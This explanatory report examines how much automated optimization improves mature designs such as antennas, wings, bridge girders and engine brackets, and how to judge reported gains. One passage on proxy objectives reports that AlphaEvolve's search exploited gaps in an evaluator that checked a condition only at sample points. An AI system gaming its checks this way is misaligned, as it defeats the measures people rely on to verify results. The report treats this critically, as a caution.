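# How much automated design optimization improves mature engineering

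## What counts as headroom in a mature design?

Automated design optimization uses computer search to improve an engineered object, such as an antenna, an aircraft wing, the layout of a chip or a sorting routine. An engineer writes down what may vary and how to score the outcome. An algorithm then tries candidates, often many thousands, and keeps the ones that score well. Much of this work concerns designs that experts have been refining for decades, and how much a search can still improve them is less obvious than it seems.

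A large improvement from automated optimization would mean that skilled people leave a lot undone even after years of trying. A small improvement is harder to interpret, because the design may be close to a limit or the search may have been weak. Distinguishing these two cases requires a few definitions.

A design is *mature* if it addresses a long-standing problem and many skilled people have already refined it under real incentives, such as fuel bills or chip sales. The *incumbent* is the best design in use or in the literature before the optimizer ran. *Headroom* is the improvement still possible over the incumbent, on a stated measure and under stated constraints. It depends heavily on those constraints. For example, a bridge has far more headroom in weight if the designer may change the material as well as the shape.

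Nobody can observe headroom directly, but two quantities bracket it. The *realized gain* is the improvement that an optimizer actually achieved, so the headroom was at least that large. A *proven bound* is a value that no design can beat, by a theorem or a law of physics, so the headroom cannot exceed the distance from the incumbent to the bound. For a cost to be minimized (time, weight, drag, area), the two useful ratios are:

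realized gain = (incumbent − new) / incumbent

share of the gap closed = (incumbent − new) / (incumbent − bound)

Suppose a routine takes 100 milliseconds and an optimizer reduces that to 95. The realized gain is 5%. The optimizer has closed half the gap to the proven lower bound if that bound is 90 milliseconds, but only about 6% of the gap if the bound is 20. The share of the gap closed may understate how much of the possible improvement was achieved, because the true optimum may be well above the bound. Most engineered products have no useful known bound, so only the realized gain can be calculated.

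Expert belief that a design is optimal does not establish a limit on how much it can improve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in additive combinatorics where the goal is to make a certain constant as small as possible. One simple function gives π/2, about 1.571, which was once conjectured to be the best possible value. A later construction reached 1.50992, which is 3.9% lower, and the proven lower bound before the paper was only 1.28.

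### From the part to the whole

Optimizers mostly work on parts, and customers mostly care about wholes. A *component gain* is the improvement of one part; the *system gain* is the resulting improvement of the whole product or service. For running time, Amdahl's law connects them:

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the part took before the change, and s is the factor by which the part became faster. Take a job of 100 seconds in which one part takes 20. If that part becomes 1.25 times as fast, it takes 16 seconds, the job takes 96, and the total has fallen by 4%. The same answer comes from multiplying percentages: the part's time fell by 20%, the part was 20% of the total, and 20% of 20% is 4%. Had the optimizer made the part instantaneous, the total would have fallen by only 20%. (A vendor could truthfully advertise the original change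 as "25% faster", which is one reason to convert every claim to the same form.)

The argument goes back to Amdahl (1967), which contains no equations. Gene Amdahl disputed that many processors working side by side would transform computing. Data management "housekeeping" had made up about 40% of executed instructions for roughly ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Since housekeeping seemed to run strictly in sequence, it limited the whole machine to five to seven times its sequential speed, however fast the rest became. The modern formula gives the lower figure. If 20% of the original work can't be sped up, the maximum speedup is 1/0.2, or five.

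The same reasoning applies to the weight of a bracket in an aircraft or the power draw of one block on a chip, as long as the costs add up and the other parts stay the same. When a change affects other parts, the formula can be wrong in either direction. A lighter wing needs less fuel, and carrying less fuel allows an even lighter wing, so the system gain can exceed the prediction. A faster routine can crowd other data out of a processor's memory cache, which can make the system gain smaller than predicted. Even a small percentage gain can be valuable, since 1% of a very large electricity bill can pay for a great deal of engineering.

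### Years of ordinary progress

Is 10% a lot? In some fields it is several years of work and in others it is a few weeks. A second yardstick makes this explicit by asking how long the field would have taken to get there at its usual pace:

t = ln(1 + g) / ln(1 + r)

where g is the gain in performance and r is the field's ordinary improvement per year. A 10% gain in a field that improves 3% a year is worth about 3.2 years. For a cost, 1 + g is the incumbent's value divided by the new one, so a 10% cut in cost counts as an 11.1% gain, worth about 3.6 years at the same pace.

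How much time a gain is worth therefore depends on r. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) cites measured rates for 28 technological domains that range from 3% to 65% a year. At 65%, the same 10% gain is worth about ten weeks of progress. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) extended the coverage to 1,757 domains, which hold 97% of US patents, and found that the fastest are mostly software. Those rates are predicted from the centrality of each domain's patents, so they are rougher than direct measurements. Language models are an extreme case. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Even at the bottom of that range, a 10% gain is worth about two weeks.

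Measuring a gain in years of a field's usual progress makes small gains in stagnant fields look large. If a field improves by 0.1% a year, a 1% gain counts as a decade of progress. A field's overall rate also usually combines better design with better materials and manufacturing, which a design optimizer doesn't supply. The measure works best alongside the plain percentage and should never replace it.

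### Five families of optimizer

An optimizer can only find designs within its *search space*, the set of designs it can represent and try. Within that space, methods differ in what they change and what guides those changes.

Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* describes how evolutionary algorithms change a population of designs. The engineer chooses a data structure to encode each design and a fitness function to score it. The algorithm picks high-scoring parents, alters single parents at random (mutation) or mixes values from two or more (recombination), scores the offspring and repeats. Because only the score guides the search, the method can handle noisy or discontinuous problems where calculus doesn't help. Eiben and Smith call these algorithms "approximizers" because they can find a good design but can't show whether it is the best one.

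Simulated annealing changes one design in small random steps. A search that accepts only improvements usually gets stuck at a design that no small step improves, even when much better ones exist elsewhere. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) addresses this problem with a method based on the physics of slowly cooled solids. The method accepts every improvement. It also accepts a step that worsens the objective by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where T is an artificial temperature that the program lowers in stages. When ΔE equals T, the method accepts the step 37% of the time. Once T has dropped to a quarter of that value, it accepts the same step less than 2% of the time. The design's broad arrangement settles while T is high, before the details do.

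Gradient methods change all the design variables together, in the direction that improves the objective fastest. For a wing, this requires knowing how drag responds to each of perhaps hundreds of shape variables. An adjoint method finds all these responses with one extra calculation, instead of another flow calculation for every variable. Giles (2001), in *Adjoint Methods for Aeronautical Design*, shows why with a few lines of linear algebra. A small change in one variable disturbs the flow by an amount u, which solves A u = f, and the effect on drag through the flow is gᵀu. Each variable has its own f, but A and g are the same for all of them. So the program solves Aᵀv = g once, and since gᵀu = vᵀf, it then needs only a simple multiplication for each variable. The drawback is that a gradient only describes how drag changes near the current design, so the search can get trapped in a local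 solution. Chen, Özkaya and colleagues (2025), in *Adjoint-Based Aerodynamic Shape Optimization with a Manifold Constraint Learned by Diffusion Models*, regard this as theoretically unavoidable in aerodynamics. They note that engineers often prefer evolutionary methods for moderate numbers of variables. These methods search more globally but require too much computation as the number of variables grows.

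Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, that builds a design one decision at a time, such as where to place each block. A program scores the finished design, and training uses that score, called the reward, to adjust the network so that decisions leading to high rewards become more likely. Training tends to need many complete designs, because one score at the end doesn't show which of several hundred decisions helped. The hope is that a policy trained on enough earlier problems might handle a new one with little further search, whereas ordinary annealing starts from scratch each time.

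The newest family has a large language model rewrite programs inside an evolutionary loop. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's system of that name. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the code that may change, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. Each round then goes like this:

- A sampler draws a parent program from a database, plus some other past programs for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores.
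- The language model writes an edit, as passages of code to find and passages to put in their place.
- The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program, with cheap tests early on to weed out failures.
- Promising programs go into the database with their scores and may become parents in turn.

AlphaEvolve used two models at launch, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one to supply occasional better ideas. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its database as using island models or MAP-Elites to stop the population from collapsing into near-copies. Island models evolve separate groups of programs side by side, while MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type. The evolved program can also be a search routine instead of the design itself. Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved such routines, giving each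 a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object so far. One slow call to a language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates.

All of this needs a score that a computer can produce unaided, and Novikov and colleagues accept that this rules out tasks that depend on manual experiments. People still have to write the evaluator, and Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* makes this the customer's responsibility. It is less clear how much work this takes. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to prepare a mathematical problem, while *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that steered AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. These accounts can both be true if the hours cover the first set-up and the months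 cover revisions made in response to early results. Georgiev and colleagues also found that experts in a problem always got much better results from the system than other users did, so gains that appear to come from the system are often partly due to the expert using it.

### Three checks on a reported gain

A percentage improvement means little unless the reader knows the *baseline*, the design or method used for comparison. Suppose the best routine in use takes 92 milliseconds, a textbook version takes 120, and an optimizer finds one that takes 90. The new routine takes 25% less time than the textbook version and 2.2% less than the best one in use, and only the smaller figure is relevant to headroom in a mature design. Program-evolving systems can very easily produce the larger kind of gain because, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* puts it, the starting program is typically naive. A comparison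 between two optimizers can also mislead, because it favors the newer method unless the older one gets comparable computing time and tuning.

An optimizer usually improves a *proxy objective*, a quantity that is quick to compute and stands in for the one that matters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave an example in 1983. Chip designers placed circuits so as to keep the wires short, because short wires make a fast machine, but the placements with the shortest wires could be too congested to wire. In aerodynamics, Chen and colleagues warn that an optimizer may produce irregular shapes on which the flow simulation becomes less accurate or fails to converge. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" with AlphaEvolve. When a condition such as positivity should hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at separate points, the search could exploit the gaps. More search power tends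 to make this worse, because a stronger search is better at finding designs that improve the proxy but not the real objective. Measurements in a wind tunnel, on a finished chip or in a live data center can show whether the real objective improved, which the optimizer's own score cannot, and they are more convincing when someone other than the optimizer's developers takes them.

The remaining check is whether the gain reached the whole system. Amdahl's law gives the expected size of a component's gain at the system level, but the gain can also vanish, for instance when another part limits performance or when the new design is too awkward to build or maintain. Measuring the whole system before and after the change is therefore better evidence than multiplying a component benchmark by the component's share of the total, which assumes that nothing else changed.

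## What did evolved antennas achieve?

The first computer-evolved hardware in space was an antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three 25-kilogram satellites that flew from March to June 2006. The evolved design can be compared directly with a human one, because a contractor had designed an antenna by hand for the same satellites and engineers measured both designs on a mock-up.

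### One specification, two targets

Antenna gain describes how strongly an antenna sends or receives in one direction, compared with an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It is unrelated to an optimizer's gain over an incumbent. Engineers state antenna gain in decibels (dB), a logarithmic unit. Zero dB means equal to the ideal antenna, and every extra 3 dB roughly doubles the power.

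*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the mission's requirements for the antenna. Its gain had to be at least 0 dB in every direction between 40° and 80° from the vertical, for circularly polarized waves, whose electric field rotates as they travel. It had to work at two well-separated frequencies, 8,470 MHz for sending and 7,209 MHz for receiving. Its voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which measures how much of the signal is reflected where the antenna meets its cable (1 means no reflection), had to stay under 1.2 when sending and 1.5 when receiving. The antenna also had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide. The hard part was getting a wide beam, circular polarization and a wide band from one small antenna.

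The contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, chose a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires that spiral around a common axis. Each wire carries the same signal a quarter of a cycle after its neighbor, which requires a phasing circuit. ST5's managers had also issued a "desired" pattern with more antenna gain near the horizon, 2 dB at 80° and 4 dB at 90°, and the laboratory tuned its helix toward that pattern. The helix did not strictly meet the required pattern, but the managers accepted it. The evolutionary team, led from NASA's Ames Research Center, worked independently. Its main algorithm optimized for the required pattern and did not use the desired one.

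### How the program built and scored a wire

The team wrote two genetic algorithms. Both evolved a single wire arm and added three copies of it, rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°, to make a four-armed antenna.

One algorithm allowed the arm to branch by storing it as a tree of drawing commands, with the wire forking wherever the tree did. The command forward(1.0, 0.032) adds a straight wire 1 cm long with a radius of 0.032 cm, and rotate-z(0.52) turns the drawing direction by 30° about the vertical axis before the next wire. The other algorithm allowed no branches and stored only the coordinates of each joint, or 12 numbers for an arm of four segments.

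The branching algorithm gave each antenna a score F, to be made as small as possible:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

- *vswr* is the product of the standing wave ratios at the two frequencies, after an adjustment. A transmit ratio v above 1.15 counts as v + 2(v − 1.15). Anything below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so the search has no reason to go lower. The receive ratio follows the same rule with 1.25 in place of 1.15.
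- *gain* is 1 + 0.1 × Σ max(0, 0.5 − G), where G is the antenna gain in dB in one direction. The sum covers directions at 5° intervals, from 40° to 90° from the vertical and all the way around. The target is 0.5 dB and not 0 in order to leave room for simulation error.
- *outlier* is 1 plus 0.1 for every direction in which G is below 0.01 dB.

The best possible F is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1, or 1.21. A transmit ratio of 1.3, slightly over the limit, counts as 1.6 and makes F 45% worse. A single direction at −0.5 dB raises the other two terms from 1 to 1.1, which makes F 21% worse.

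The team simulated the designs with NEC4, a standard program for wire antennas. Each satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across and slow to simulate, so during the search they modeled the antenna on an infinite metal plane. They then checked good designs on a plate the shape and size of the satellite's top. To allow for imprecise manufacturing, they also scored each branching design several times with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. According to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, the initial design took about 10 hours of computing.

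The more flexible search space did little to improve performance. In *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) report that the best antennas from the two algorithms performed very similarly.

### The tests and the change of orbit

The team built the best branching design and tested it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. Lohn and colleagues describe the antenna as fully compliant, though its measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attribute the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict compliance after proper matching.

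Then NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed at least −5 dB within 40° of the vertical, which the four-armed design could not provide because a symmetric antenna of that kind sends nothing straight up. The team switched to a single bent wire and gave up branches, which had been difficult to build accurately. They also rewrote the score to set a separate target and weight for each angle from the vertical, and to penalize unevenness around the axis, because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) reports that the team evolved and prototyped two new antennas within one month of the change, and that both were acceptable. The first design had taken about three person-months to reach a prototype, compared with about five for the helix.

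The comparison on the mock-up comes from Linden, Hornby and colleagues. Each satellite carried one antenna on top and one underneath, so they measured pairs:

| Pair on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional helices | 38% |
| One helix, one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

They do not define efficiency, which normally means the share of the supplied power that an antenna radiates. By that definition, the evolved pair radiated 2.4 times as much power as the two helices from the same supply. No antenna can radiate more power than it receives, so 100% is a proven limit. The evolved pair closed 89% of the gap between the helices' efficiency and that limit. The evolved antenna also did not need the phasing circuit, which saved design work and removed parts that could fail.

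NASA flew three satellites, each with one evolved antenna and one conventional helix, so the 80% figure is closer to what flew than the 93% figure. The 80% is still approximate, because the published patterns for the mixed pair come from an evolved antenna numbered ST5-104.33, whereas the flight design was ST5-33-142-7.

### How good was the helix?

The increase from 38% to 93% is large, but it is weak evidence of how much mature designs can still improve. Engineers have long known the quadrifilar helix, but nobody had spent years refining one for this satellite, pair of frequencies and orbit. The existing antenna was one contractor's design for a new and unusual specification, and a second team of good antenna engineers might have beaten it too. The contractor had also tuned it for high gain near the horizon in the original orbit. If nobody retuned it for the new orbit, part of the difference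 measured on the mock-up comes from the change of orbit.

The designers, Lohn, Hornby and Linden, respond that the helix was a serious professional effort. In their 2004 entry for an award for human-competitive results, they point out that the contractor had won the job against several competing organizations, and that its antenna still missed the requirements while theirs met them. This shows that the helix wasn't a deliberately weak comparison, but not that it was close to the best people could do, since an agency usually picks a contractor before the final design exists, and partly on price. The entry also doesn't mention that the helix followed a different pattern with the managers' consent, which the team's own 2003 paper had explained.

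The team called the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's in its 2004 entry and 2008 paper, but *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) says that both "outperformed" it. These statements concern the first, four-armed antennas, while the efficiency figures are for pairs on a satellite and probably involve the later single-wire designs. That may be why accounts of the same project include both "comparable" and a 2.4-fold difference. The best-supported claim is that evolution matched a competent contractor on a new problem in somewhat less time, and that it adapted quickly when the problem changed. The efficiency advantage is probably real, but its size depends on a baseline that nobody else tried to improve.

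### The Mars Odyssey helix

A few years earlier, members of the same group had tried to improve on the quadrifilar helical antenna of NASA's Mars Odyssey orbiter, which was already on its way to Mars. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Quadrifilar Helical and Yagi-Uda Antennas*, Lohn, Kraus and colleagues report a design with about a quarter of the volume and an average gain 93% higher at 400 MHz and 48% higher at 438 MHz. They simulated the antenna but did not build it.

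The percentages are also misleading because they are ratios of decibel values. Decibels are logarithmic, so dividing one value by another gives a number with no physical meaning, which can make the improvement look larger or smaller than it was. The last row of the table shows this for a second antenna in the same paper, a feed for the Arecibo radio telescope.

| Antenna | Benchmark | Evolved | Reported improvement | Increase in power |
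|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odyssey helix, 400 MHz | 1.95 dB | 3.77 dB | 93% | 52% |
| Odyssey helix, 438 MHz | 1.90 dB | 2.82 dB | 48% | 24% |
| Arecibo feed, 251 MHz | 10.34 dB | 11.15 dB | 7.8% | 21% |

Increases of 52% and 24% would still be large, but there are reasons to doubt the Odyssey benchmark. Lohn and colleagues lacked exact specifications for the real antenna and modeled it from the best data they had. Their model gave it a VSWR of 77 to 104, far above the design limit of 2. At 77, an antenna reflects about 95% of the power. NASA is unlikely to have sent such an antenna to Mars, so the model was probably wrong in some important way. The evolved antenna's VSWR of 5 to 20 was better but also far outside the limit. The strictest VSWR target in the search was 20, which did little to push designs lower. Only one run in five beat the benchmark.

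The evolved helix also had the advantage of a simulation that included a rough model of the large aluminum fuel tank beside the antenna on the spacecraft. The original designers had worked as if the antenna were alone in space. Lohn and colleagues count this in evolution's favor because designing around nearby structures by hand is daunting. That is a reasonable argument for the method, but some of the improvement came from the more complete model, and an engineer with the same model might have achieved part of it. ST5 is a cleaner comparison in this respect because the search did not model the body of the satellite.

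The Arecibo feed, a Yagi-Uda antenna (the type once common on rooftops for television), was compared with an antenna that Linden had evolved earlier, not with a human design. The most important goal for the feed was to keep signals from the side and rear at least 25 dB below the main beam, to shut out nearby radio and television towers. The new score omitted this goal, on the theory that a stronger main beam would automatically weaken signals from other directions. In the best design, simulated without a ground plane, those signals were only 7.5 dB below the main beam.

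Simulations of antennas like these can be reliable. Linden and colleagues built another evolved antenna, for a NASA relay satellite, and the laboratory results agreed well with the predictions. The problem with the Odyssey result is mostly what the team simulated.

### Do large improvements recur?

Evolved antennas have improved on conventional designs, but the large gains mostly come from new specifications, as with ST5. *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2015) reports that the evolved antennas on LADEE, a NASA lunar mission that ended in April 2014, provided 65% more downlink coverage and cost 44% less than the conventional antennas NASA had considered. They were the mission's only antennas and worked better than expected for eight months, which is stronger evidence of usefulness than any simulation. But the designers made the comparison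 themselves, and only against the options for a single mission.

A tougher baseline is an antenna that scientists already use. The Askaryan Radio Array detects radio pulses from very energetic neutrinos in Antarctic ice, using antennas that must fit down narrow boreholes. In *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity*, Rolla, Machtay and colleagues (2021) evolved a replacement for one of its two antenna types, a pair of cones described by six numbers. They scored each design by the effective volume of ice in which the array could detect neutrinos, which is proportional to the number it detects. After 1,550 designs, they reported a 22% improvement over the antenna in service, though the scores they list, 5.25 against 4.38, give 20%. Each score had a random error of about 0.2, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate, so the true improvement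 may be a little smaller.

That score left out power lost to reflection where the antenna meets its circuit. When Rolla and colleagues included this loss, using a simple matching circuit tuned to one frequency, their best design fell from 5.25 to 4.00. That is below the incumbent's 4.38, but the incumbent's figure did not include the loss. Four other evolved designs stayed above 4.38 with the loss included, so some improvement probably exists, and a better matching circuit would reduce the loss. The group planned to build a prototype, but to put an evolved antenna in the ice only if it doubled the incumbent's sensitivity.

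Newer work searches a larger range of shapes. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) divides a flat antenna into a grid of cells, each either metal or empty. A 10-by-10 grid allows about 10³⁰ shapes, and an accurate simulation of one can take several minutes, so a trained model replaces most of the simulations. Bekasiewicz, Dzwonkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Oriented Automatic Design of Topologically Agnostic Antenna Structure*, generate random shapes, select the promising ones and fine-tune those. Their antenna covers more than 600 MHz around 6.5 GHz, and they report that their method outperformed another tuning method. That result doesn't show how either method compares with a leading human design. *Alpha-RF* (2026) does compare automated designs with human ones, but for a related component, the radio-frequency filter. It reports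 designs as good as or better than those of experienced engineers on six specifications, in nearly a thousandth of the time.

Speed is also the main result of the most recent antenna project. Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt to Prototype*, gave a language model, Claude Fable 5, a written specification for a satellite-navigation antenna with a built-in amplifier. The model ran professional simulation and layout software itself and produced a complete set of manufacturing files in about two hours, while engineers reviewed its work and asked for corrections. In simulation, the antenna had a gain of 5.15 dB, above the required 3 dB, and met every other requirement. The team had not yet built or measured the board. The antenna is a square patch with two trimmed corners, a standard solution that the model chose and tuned. The team compared it with the specification, not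 with the best product on the market.

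## How much weight and drag do optimizers remove from aircraft and bridges?

Airliner wings and suspension bridges are far more mature designs than an antenna for a single satellite mission. Manufacturers have worked for decades to make wings lighter because each extra kilogram makes an airliner burn more fuel on every flight. The standard girder for suspension bridges has changed little since the 1950s. Published weight savings range from 2–5% for the internal structure of a whole wing to 84% for one engine bracket. Most of that spread comes from differences in how good the starting design was and how much of the structure the percentage covers.

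### How topology optimization works

Ordinary structural optimization adjusts the thickness of plates that an engineer has already drawn. Topology optimization decides where there should be any material at all, so it can produce holes and struts that nobody drew. The method dates from 1988. Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, describe the usual version, which works like this:

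1. An engineer specifies the available space, the loads and the supports, and a program divides the space into small blocks called elements.
2. Each element gets a density ρ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). These densities are the design variables.
3. The program sets the stiffness of each element to E = ρᵖE₀, where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and p is a penalty that typically ends at 3.
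4. It solves K u = F, where F is the loads, K combines the stiffness of all the elements, and u is how far each point moves. The product C = uᵀF is the *compliance*, which is low for a stiff structure.
5. It calculates the sensitivity of C to a small change in each density.
6. It shifts material toward the elements where it reduces C the most, without exceeding a limit on total volume, and returns to step 3.

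The penalty discourages intermediate densities because a girder can't be built from half-dense steel. With p = 3, an element at half density uses 50% of the material but has only 12.5% of the stiffness, so the search pushes densities toward 0 or 1. A filter also averages each density with those of its neighbors, which prevents checkerboard patterns that look stiff only because of errors in the simulation.

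Step 5 seems expensive for a billion elements but costs very little. If the loads stay fixed, a small change in stiffness dK changes the displacements by du, where K du = −dK u. The change in compliance is therefore Fᵀdu = −uᵀdK u, and the program already knows u from step 4. For one element this becomes

∂C/∂ρ = −p ρᵖ⁻¹ E₀ (uₑᵀ k₀ uₑ)

where uₑ is the movement of the element's corners and k₀ is its stiffness matrix for a material of unit stiffness. Elements that deform a lot under load have the largest sensitivities, so they receive more material.

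The penalty creates many local optima, and a gradient search stops at one of them. Baandrup and colleagues raised p slowly from 1 to 3 to improve the odds of reaching a good one. A more serious weakness is that compliance is a proxy objective. A real structure must also resist buckling, in which a thin plate suddenly folds under compression, and fatigue, in which repeated loading causes cracks. *Simultaneous shape and topology optimization of wings* (Høghøj, Conlan-Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes buckling as highly relevant to a wing's integrity but leaves it out of the optimization, which had 27 million design variables. The largest three-dimensional problem the team knew of that included buckling had only 2 million unknowns.

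### The inside of a wing

An airliner wing is tens of meters long, but its plates are only millimeters thick, so a coarse grid of elements can't represent it. In *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017), Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark used a supercomputer to optimize the interior of a full-size wing like a Boeing 777's with 1.1 billion elements. Existing methods could handle about five million, according to Nature Asia's press release. The optimized interior resembles the bone in a bird's beak more than the straight ribs and spars of a normal wing.

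Aage and colleagues estimate that their design would reduce the mass of the wing by 2–5%, or 200–500 kg per wing, and save 40–200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft per year. The two wings together would be 400–1,000 kg lighter, which is at most about 0.4% of the takeoff weight of a fully loaded 777-200 (roughly 250 tonnes). They acknowledge that nobody could manufacture the design at the time. The estimate is also likely to be optimistic because the optimization left out buckling, which methods of the time were far from able to handle in a problem this large.

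One reason for the small gain is that much of a wing's strength comes from its skin. In *Optimal Topology of Aircraft Rib and Spar Structures under Aeroelastic Loads*, Stanford and Dunning optimized 20 ribs and two inner spars in a NASA model of an airliner wing, leaving the skin and outer spars unchanged. This typically improved measures of in-flight performance, such as stiffness, by 10–20%. They call these gains moderate and explain that the outer structure carries a substantial share of the bending and twisting loads.

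Stanford and Dunning's results also show that an optimized structure depends heavily on which loads the engineer includes. In one run, the optimizer completely filled the ribs and spars near the wingtip, where stresses are low and a human designer would save material. Weight at the tip counteracts lift and so reduces bending. When they removed the structure's own weight from the loads, most of the outer ribs disappeared. Adding material usually makes a structure stiffer, but it can make a wing bend more because a heavier aircraft needs more lift. When the optimizer could vary the total amount of rib and spar material, it kept 44% instead of the prescribed 50%, and compliance improved by 2.8%.

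Free-form optimization usually produces wing interiors that look nothing like the ribs and spars manufacturers have used almost exclusively for decades. Stanford and Dunning suggest that the new shapes may be a promising direction for wing design, or that the optimization may have omitted loads and constraints that would have produced ribs and spars. The second explanation seems at least as likely for the published free-form wings, because their optimizations leave out so many requirements.

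### A suspension-bridge girder

The deck of a long suspension bridge rests on a hollow steel box, stiffened inside by upright cross-plates called diaphragms. Baandrup and colleagues applied the billion-element method to the girder of Turkey's Osman Gazi Bridge, which opened in 2016 with a main span of 1,550 meters. They kept the outer shape, because it determines how the bridge behaves in wind, and used the program to distribute the steel inside. The model had 2.1 billion elements, and the run took 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores.

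The free-form result does not provide a weight-saving figure. Even at this resolution, the elements were up to 17 mm across, while the thinnest plates in the real girder are 6 mm. To get usable detail, the team let the program fill 3% of the space with steel, compared with 1.3% in the actual bridge. They used the result only as a guide to the layout. It showed that diaphragms curved toward the hangers (the vertical cables that hold up the deck) carried load to them more directly than straight ones. The team tried several simplified versions by hand and kept the best, which has six diaphragms per section, four of them curved, instead of the original five, plus some extra plates near the hangers. They then optimized the plate thicknesses with ordinary software.

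| Girder | Weight saving against the conventional girder |
|---|---|
| Conventional layout, optimized plate thicknesses | 13.8% |
| New layout, before thickness optimization | 12.7% |
| New layout, optimized plate thicknesses | 28.4% |

The 13.8% saving comes from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It means that ordinary thickness optimization could deliver about half of the headline figure without a new layout. The new girder is about 17% lighter than the conventional one after the same kind of tuning (0.716/0.862 = 0.83), which is the fairer estimate of what topology optimization contributed.

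Even the 17% needs some caution, because it was inferred from a gain in stiffness. The study kept the amount of steel constant, calculated how much stiffer the structure became, and treated that percentage as the percentage of weight that could be saved. This is reasonable for plates that mainly stretch or compress, since their stiffness is proportional to their thickness. But a bending plate's stiffness varies with the cube of its thickness, so the same gain in stiffness would allow a much smaller cut in weight. The optimizer could also make plates as thin as 4 mm, and it made all the stiffening troughs under the deck that thin. If fabrication or fatigue rules out such thin plates, some of the saving disappears. The baseline also differs slightly from the girder in service, because the real bridge has truss diaphragms and the study compared designs with solid ones.

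Baandrup and colleagues accept that the new girder still needs checks for buckling, fatigue and wind vibration. They expect these checks to leave the overall conclusion unchanged, and they note that the peak stresses are about the same as before. To the objection that designing a few curved plates doesn't require a supercomputer, they reply that a simpler search could only have been set up by someone who already knew that the number and curvature of the diaphragms mattered, which nobody knew until the large run showed it.

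A lighter girder allows lighter cables, towers and foundations. The team estimates that 8,200 tonnes saved in the girder would save 13,000 tonnes of steel in the whole bridge. The total is larger in tonnes but smaller as a percentage, at about 19% of the bridge's 68,600 tonnes of steel. (They also report a saving of 19,000 cubic meters of concrete. Their own method gives about 29,000, which fits their carbon estimate better, so the published figure may be a misprint.)

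A girder has much more room for weight savings than a wing, probably because bridge engineers were not trying very hard to minimize weight. They had refined the conventional girder mainly for cost, and steel plates in a simple, repetitive pattern are cheap to fabricate. Unlike airlines, bridge owners mostly don't pay for weight every day. Baandrup and colleagues argue that the industry should shift its attention from construction cost to the amount of material. Weight may get more attention for spans beyond 3 km, where the bridge's own weight would make up more than 90% of the load.

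### Brackets and ribs

Weight savings on single parts are much larger. In 2013 GE and GrabCAD, an online community of engineers, held a public contest to make a titanium bracket used to lift and move jet engines 30% lighter. GE (2013) reports that the winning design weighed 327 grams, 84% less than the original's 2,033 grams. Its designer, M Arie Kurniawan, an engineer in Indonesia, took his inspiration from the H-beam, a standard steel profile. GE printed ten finalists in titanium and pulled them with forces of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds, and only one broke.

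Optimization software later cut much of the same part's weight, but less than Kurniawan did. American Machinist's *For Aircraft Engine Bracket, 3DP Completes the Optimization* describes a bracket from the software company Frustum that met the contest's load requirements and weighed 70% less than the original. At about 610 grams, it was nearly twice as heavy as the winning entry. The comparison is a little unfair to the software, because Kurniawan's design was the best of nearly 700 and the heavier bracket may have a larger safety margin, but the contest is still poor evidence that software can find savings that people can't.

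The original bracket was heavier than it needed to be. GE's *Let the Global Brain Do the Thinking* (2014) calls such brackets reliable but bulky, and *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge* reports that several entrants cut the weight by 80%. Since outsiders could do this in about two months, the bracket was not a mature design for weight. Engineers had little reason to refine it, because the whole saving is 1.7 kg on an engine that weighs about 5,800 kg. The contest also encouraged 3D printing, which allows shapes that would be difficult to machine, so the entrants probably had more designs to choose from than the original designer did.

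The contest also left out vibration. According to GE's *Meet the Makers*, the bracket must withstand strong vibrations in flight as well as support the engine during handling. GrabCAD's rules describe only static loads, which the testers applied one at a time. A design that passes those tests could still crack after thousands of hours of vibration, and an automated search that doesn't account for vibration may remove the material that would prevent the cracks.

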